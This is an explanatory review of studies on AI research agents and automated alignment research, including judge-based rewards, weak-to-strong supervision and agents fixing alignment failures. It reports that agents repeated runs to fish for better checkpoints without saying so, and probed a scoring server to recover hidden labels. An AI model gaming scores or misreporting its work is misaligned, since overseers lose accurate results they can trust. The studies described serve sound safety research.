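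No simple program can score these replications, so other models determine the reward. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. Codex then inspects the attempt, including the code and the full record of the agent's actions, and can rerun the code. It scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores. Several of these scores depend on how the agent worked, so the method combines outcome-based reinforcement with process supervision.

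Late in training, Codex also weighted each turn by how much it had mattered. For example, in an attempt with three equally long turns and an advantage of 1.34, weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 would give the turns advantages of 2.68, 0.67 and 0.67, leaving the total unchanged. When Falck and colleagues removed these weights from a late version of Faraday, its reward collapsed after about 50 updates. But roughly the first three-quarters of training had given every turn equal credit, so the weights may matter mainly after the easier improvements have been made.

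Training involved about 53,000 attempts, more than half of them limited to 30 minutes. The same number of attempts at 40 H100 hours each would take about 2.1 million H100 hours.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine learning tasks. It had trained on those tasks, so the better test is the 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, where it beat both models on 60%. Its average score on these was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before reinforcement, Faraday's underlying Qwen model, with the same access to Codex, was the weakest agent in the comparison, so the training helped. Falck and colleagues also spent 24 rounds improving GPT-5.5's instructions, but this hardly narrowed its gap with Faraday.

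Some of the improvement looks like research taste. In one replication, Codex tried to set a network's weights by hand when training failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. In another, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the variation, while GPT-5.5 ran each one once. The best experts in TasteVal made a similar check, which the leading models often skipped. But Falck and colleagues looked for examples among the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead, so these habits may be less common elsewhere.

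The main weakness in the evidence is that similar judges produced the training rewards and the test scores. Falck and colleagues asked human experts to rank attempts on tasks where their judge disagreed most with a simpler one. The correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.19, and the correlation between two experts was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the judge ordered two attempts the same way as an expert about 60% of the time, and two experts agreed about 65% of the time. In a separate study of 41 cases in which the judge strongly favored Faraday, people preferred Faraday to both other agents in 29. That is well above chance, but it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

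Faraday's question also comes from the paper, so Faraday practices designing experiments and interpreting results but not deciding what is worth studying. In a small test on newer problems, Falck and colleagues changed the dataset or the claim in ten papers, and the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 resulting tasks. They had not checked the judge against human judgments on tasks of this kind.

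### Where agents fail at open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom and much more time. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personalities of language models and one on detecting changes in tabular data that could mislead a model. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a conference paper on each question, with $3,000 for its running costs and separate credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

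They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. Their first hypotheses also resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but the agents made poor decisions about what to do next.

The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up after weak negative results. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents in TasteVal rarely gave up on an idea, while the agents in these two projects gave up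 on good ideas too early and then held on to a poor one. Both mistakes come from misjudging how much a result shows.

An AI reviewer also gave the agents criticism they could have used. It rejected every draft and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. But both papers were poor, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

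The exact scores don't mean much, because there were only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on the question about changing data. It managed its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

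In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports a test with a clearer measure of success. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO or had internet access.

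Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but only 15% after adjusting for the extra training time its technique required. The technique also seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If an agent makes ten identical runs and reports only the best, the reported score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

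Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but having the right idea was not enough to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on part of SDPO but still fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

Results are modest when agents also choose the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference, and low on novelty. The paper concludes that agents now most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

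### Whether taste emerges from outcome training

If outcome-based reinforcement teaches taste, it could explain why measured taste has risen so fast. The compute multiplier of the leading models on TasteVal has doubled every three months since December 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research. Published accounts such as *Avalon-M1* and *MiMo-V2.6* describe reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, and the leading laboratories probably train their models this way too.

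But those laboratories don't disclose everything their models learned from. Over the same period they may also have improved pretraining, paid experts for demonstrations, or trained on their own researchers' session logs. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much each method contributed.

Models do best on tasks with a clear score and worst at choosing problems. This is only weak evidence that outcome training taught them most of what they know. A model that had learned only by imitation might have the same weakness, because people also find choosing problems hard and rarely document it.

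The controlled experiments are more informative, but they support only part of the claim. Faraday shows that a model can get better at designing and running experiments without recordings of researchers. However, its rewards came from rubrics that rewarded good scientific practice, so the model didn't learn those habits from results alone. Si and colleagues rewarded only results, and their model learned to propose safer ideas but didn't find better ones. Neither experiment trained an agent to choose research problems.

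A laboratory could learn much more by running TasteVal on versions of one model saved before and after each stage of training. Six attempts at each of the eight tasks would come to about $13,500 per version at Claude Opus 5.5's average cost. If most of the improvement came during outcome-based reinforcement, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If it came earlier, or during training on expert demonstrations, recordings of researchers would look more valuable.

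## Alignment research agents, where results are hard to score

A laboratory can reward an agent for making a model more accurate because it can measure accuracy. In alignment research, the most important question is often whether a future AI system will behave safely once people depend on it, and nobody can release a possibly dangerous system to find out. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as a model's answers to test questions, and judge what the results imply about the real risk. This makes reinforcement learning based on outcomes harder to use and learning from experts more attractive.

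### Three ways to check alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into "number-go-up", "normal science" and "conceptual research", based on how people can check it.

| How people check it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|
| **Against a number** | Reducing how often a model tells users what they want to hear |
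| **By ordinary experiment** | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly in unrelated conversations |
| **Only by argument** | Working out how an AI system might deceive its developers in ways that nobody can test yet |

The insecure code experiment has no score for research quality. Other researchers have to judge whether it was informative and whether the explanation fits the results, but they can test the explanation with more experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can run experiments on a model quickly and look inside it.

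When people can check a claim only by argument, they often keep disagreeing, as they do in philosophy. Carlsmith divides work by how people can check it, not by how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it. A question can also become testable later. Researchers discussed AI systems that deceive their developers long before any model was capable enough for experiments on the subject.

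*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that even agents with no intention to deceive could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. One reason is that an assessment has to combine many pieces of evidence, which may not be independent. Suppose a new model starts with even odds of being safe, and each of ten studies would double those odds on its own. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may count for little more than one study, which would leave that chance near one in three.

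Other sciences correct such mistakes over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves moved through a medium called the aether, until experiments helped persuade them otherwise. But an overoptimistic safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

### Judging the work and judging its source

A reader can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by finding out who wrote and reviewed it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Process-focused evaluation is broader than process supervision because it covers any evidence about how far to trust the source, including how developers trained an AI and how it behaves on easier problems.

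People usually combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a researcher reviewing a colleague's paper relies on the colleague having tried to get it right, but an AI trained to win approval may not have tried to do that.

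Carlsmith suggests that if an AI learned from enough of a top researcher's work, people might trust it to act as that researcher would, even on questions where they can't check its answers. He considers it an open question whether this would work with realistic amounts of data and no direct record of the researcher's thoughts. A developer could test this on a smaller scale by training a model on a researcher's choices in easy problems and checking whether it makes the choices the researcher would in harder ones.

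### A search for better ways to supervise strong models

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, turned this open alignment problem into one with a score. It used a weak model in place of the human supervisors and a stronger model in place of the AI they would supervise. The weak model labeled the better reply in each pair of chatbot replies, but it often made mistakes. The problem was to train the strong model on these labels without teaching it the same mistakes. An agent that learns from fallible human experts faces much the same difficulty.

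The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of those 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

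Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel and shared their findings. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned the PGR of each submission. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

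Wen and colleagues don't report training Claude on these scores. The agents read their results and decided what to try next, as the models did in the search by Si and colleagues. The experiment shows what agents can find when they can keep checking a score, but it isn't evidence that rewards taught them research taste.

The number of attempts may explain much of the agents' lead. *Takes on automating alignment*, a forum post, suggests that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. But when the researchers didn't give each agent a different starting direction, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR only about three times the human one.

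The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried both possible labels for a single example and compared the scores to find the correct one. In a mathematics version of the task, one agent ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the task resistant to cheating but predicted none of these tricks.

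The agents' best method also worked on other data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers then adapted one of the agents' better ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within random variation. They tried only one idea and suspect they implemented it too simply. Still, they found that the agents' ideas tended to depend on features of the particular models and data. A researcher with good taste might have preferred a lower-scoring method that relied on something more general, but the agents' score did not reward that choice.

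### Ten alignment failures with known tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a wider range of problems and tested their solutions more thoroughly. The problems were ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, used each one to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score.

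Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on just one benchmark.

They also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The one for jailbreaks contained an unfamiliar type of attack, and the one for power seeking contained new text-based games. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced the bad behavior in almost all audits by Petri, a tool that uses another model to invent situations that might provoke it. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment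 failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalize.

This is much better evidence than a high score on the agents' own benchmarks, but the improvements may have weakened the models' other abilities. The small models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's abilities, but their tests could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

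In another experiment, closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for data to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, so the audits weren't an independent test.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop a method and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake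 it. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities.

But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts at each failure and could learn from them. Luck also raises the best score among that many attempts. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would still be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

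They also tested whether human ideas helped as starting points. In 30 runs each, agents that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This is better evidence about taste, because both groups could test and revise their ideas. However, all the agents also had a survey of published methods, and their choices followed the literature closely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used an approach from the same earlier paper. The agents may have gained little from a researcher's idea because the survey already gave them much of the field's judgment.

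Both studies suggest that an agent that can make many cheap attempts doesn't need much taste to find a method that raises a given score. People still had to decide which problems mattered, which tests represented them and which scores to believe. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of their paper with a narrower title, emphasizes that evaluations chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive to score.

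Agents don't seem ready to take over designing the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people directing agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still crucial, especially for coming up with ideas. It also introduced HackBench, a test on which current research agents were not good enough at finding reward hacks.

The agents' own records could become training data. Wen and colleagues point out that agents' logs keep the failed ideas that researchers rarely publish. Chen and colleagues had each agent rank several candidate methods, then write a short paper explaining its choice, which it couldn't change after seeing the score. The resulting 1,601 papers contain much of what a decision record would, but they show a model's judgment, and only on problems that already have a score.

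### Predicting the other experiments in a safety paper

Alignment experiments often have no score, but a published paper shows which experiments its authors thought worth running. In July 2026, researchers used this to test models' judgment. They took four recent alignment papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to predict the other experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether any proposal varied the same thing as a hidden experiment and measured the result in a comparable way.

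The results depended more on the paper than on the model. For a paper about training models on descriptions of their intended values, the seven models together found all eight hidden experiments. For a paper about models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues, they found two of seven. The other five involved inoculation prompting, which means asking for bad behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly unprompted. No model suggested a link to inoculation prompting. Even when the researchers revealed one of those five findings, the models proposed the most closely related hidden experiment in only about a quarter of runs. More capable models weren't consistently better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on all four papers.

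A commenter pointed out that the researchers had wrongly marked Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper that came out after the model did. The researchers had checked for memorization by asking the models whether they recognized each paper, and conceded that this was a poor test. They and the commenter agreed that memorization probably didn't explain the results. The commenter was more concerned about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

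The commenter also pointed out that some papers could have gone in many justifiable directions, which makes other proposals hard to grade. In the paper about cues, the authors trained models on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. GPT-5.5 proposed making the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, to test whether the particular cue mattered. The researchers considered this a valid idea, but it earned no credit because the paper didn't include it.

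The test therefore measures a paper's predictability at least as much as a model's judgment. It also doesn't show whether recordings would help. The paper about cues shares many authors with an earlier study of the same phenomenon. If their idea of testing inoculation prompting came from working on that study, a recording of the new project might not show where it came from.

### Whether imitating safety researchers is safer

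*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a 2023 proposal to record alignment researchers, describes imitation as safer because an imitator does what people do and isn't trying to raise a score. It also expresses the hope that collecting data first would give alignment researchers an advantage over people working to make AI more capable.

An agent that does what a person would do also makes the same mistakes. A model trained on the work of nineteenth-century physicists would probably have designed experiments around the aether. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents trained on flawed human judgments to repeat those flaws in their own research. An agent that imitates people imperfectly can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

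Still, imitation has an advantage over training for human approval. Approval training reinforces whatever reviewers like, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones reviewers miss. Imitation doesn't select for such errors, and if an imitator's errors resemble ordinary human errors, reviewers have a better chance of catching them.

An agent trained by imitation may still pursue high scores, even though imitation training doesn't reward them. Most current language models have already been trained with reinforcement learning, and training them on recordings might not undo its effects. The recordings would also show many people trying to raise benchmark scores. And a developer who runs 150 attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select an inflated score, even if the agent never meant to cheat.

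Later reinforcement could also undo the benefit. Developers will be tempted to improve an imitator by rewarding results, and the 2023 proposal itself allowed some reward-based training at the end. Its author suspected that a model with less of this training would become more capable before it learned to game the reward. But reinforcement can erase what a model learned from people, as OpenAI found in Minecraft, and a research agent might lose honest habits the same way. Restricting rewards as MONA does could reduce the risk. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* warns that developers who have built a system around outcomes may find it hard to move away from them.

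A developer could test the safety claim by training one copy of a model on researchers' traces and another on results, until they did equally good research. The developer would then give both copies tasks with known opportunities to cheat, such as the server that gave away Wen and colleagues' labels, count how often each cheated, and repeat the test after further reinforcement. No public study appears to have made this comparison. *Aligning Autoresearch* also argues that aligning research agents with people is probably safer, but its method uses reinforcement, with simulated human colleagues and rubrics that reflect expert judgment, so an agent could learn to exploit the simulation or the rubric.

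### Who benefits from the recordings

Recordings of alignment researchers could also speed up the development of more capable AI, because habits such as checking a baseline are useful in both alignment and capabilities research. Alignment researchers have lost much of the head start the 2023 author hoped for, since Meta has recorded its staff at work and Anthropic has studied its own researchers' coding sessions.

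A better argument that the recordings would give alignment an advantage is that capabilities research needs them less. Developers can usually train capabilities research agents on scored results, which is often impossible in alignment research. Carlsmith adds that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that efforts motivated by safety would probably add little to capabilities. Recordings of people criticizing safety arguments or working out how an AI system could fail might give alignment the largest advantage, but this is also the work in which it is hardest to tell whose judgment is good.

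Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith lists a shortage of data and experts among the serious obstacles to automating it. If 100 alignment researchers recorded their work for a year, and each made one significant decision on each of 240 working days, they would record 24,000 decisions, less than twice as many as Gong and colleagues extracted from public code. If each researcher started two projects that year, only 200 of those decisions would be about which problem to work on.

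Researchers in a small field may also share blind spots, which recording more of them wouldn't correct. The safety researchers in TASTE disagreed about many proposals, but they may still share assumptions about how a dangerous AI would behave. Agents trained on recordings of researchers who share an assumption might produce hundreds of studies that appear to confirm one another but all depend on that assumption.

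A small collection of recordings could still help test agents. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the documents, meeting notes and code from a completed project, then comparing how well the agent and human researchers continue the work. The project would have to be newer than the agent's training data. A few dozen such projects would be far too few to teach research taste, but they might show whether an agent trained another way had acquired it.
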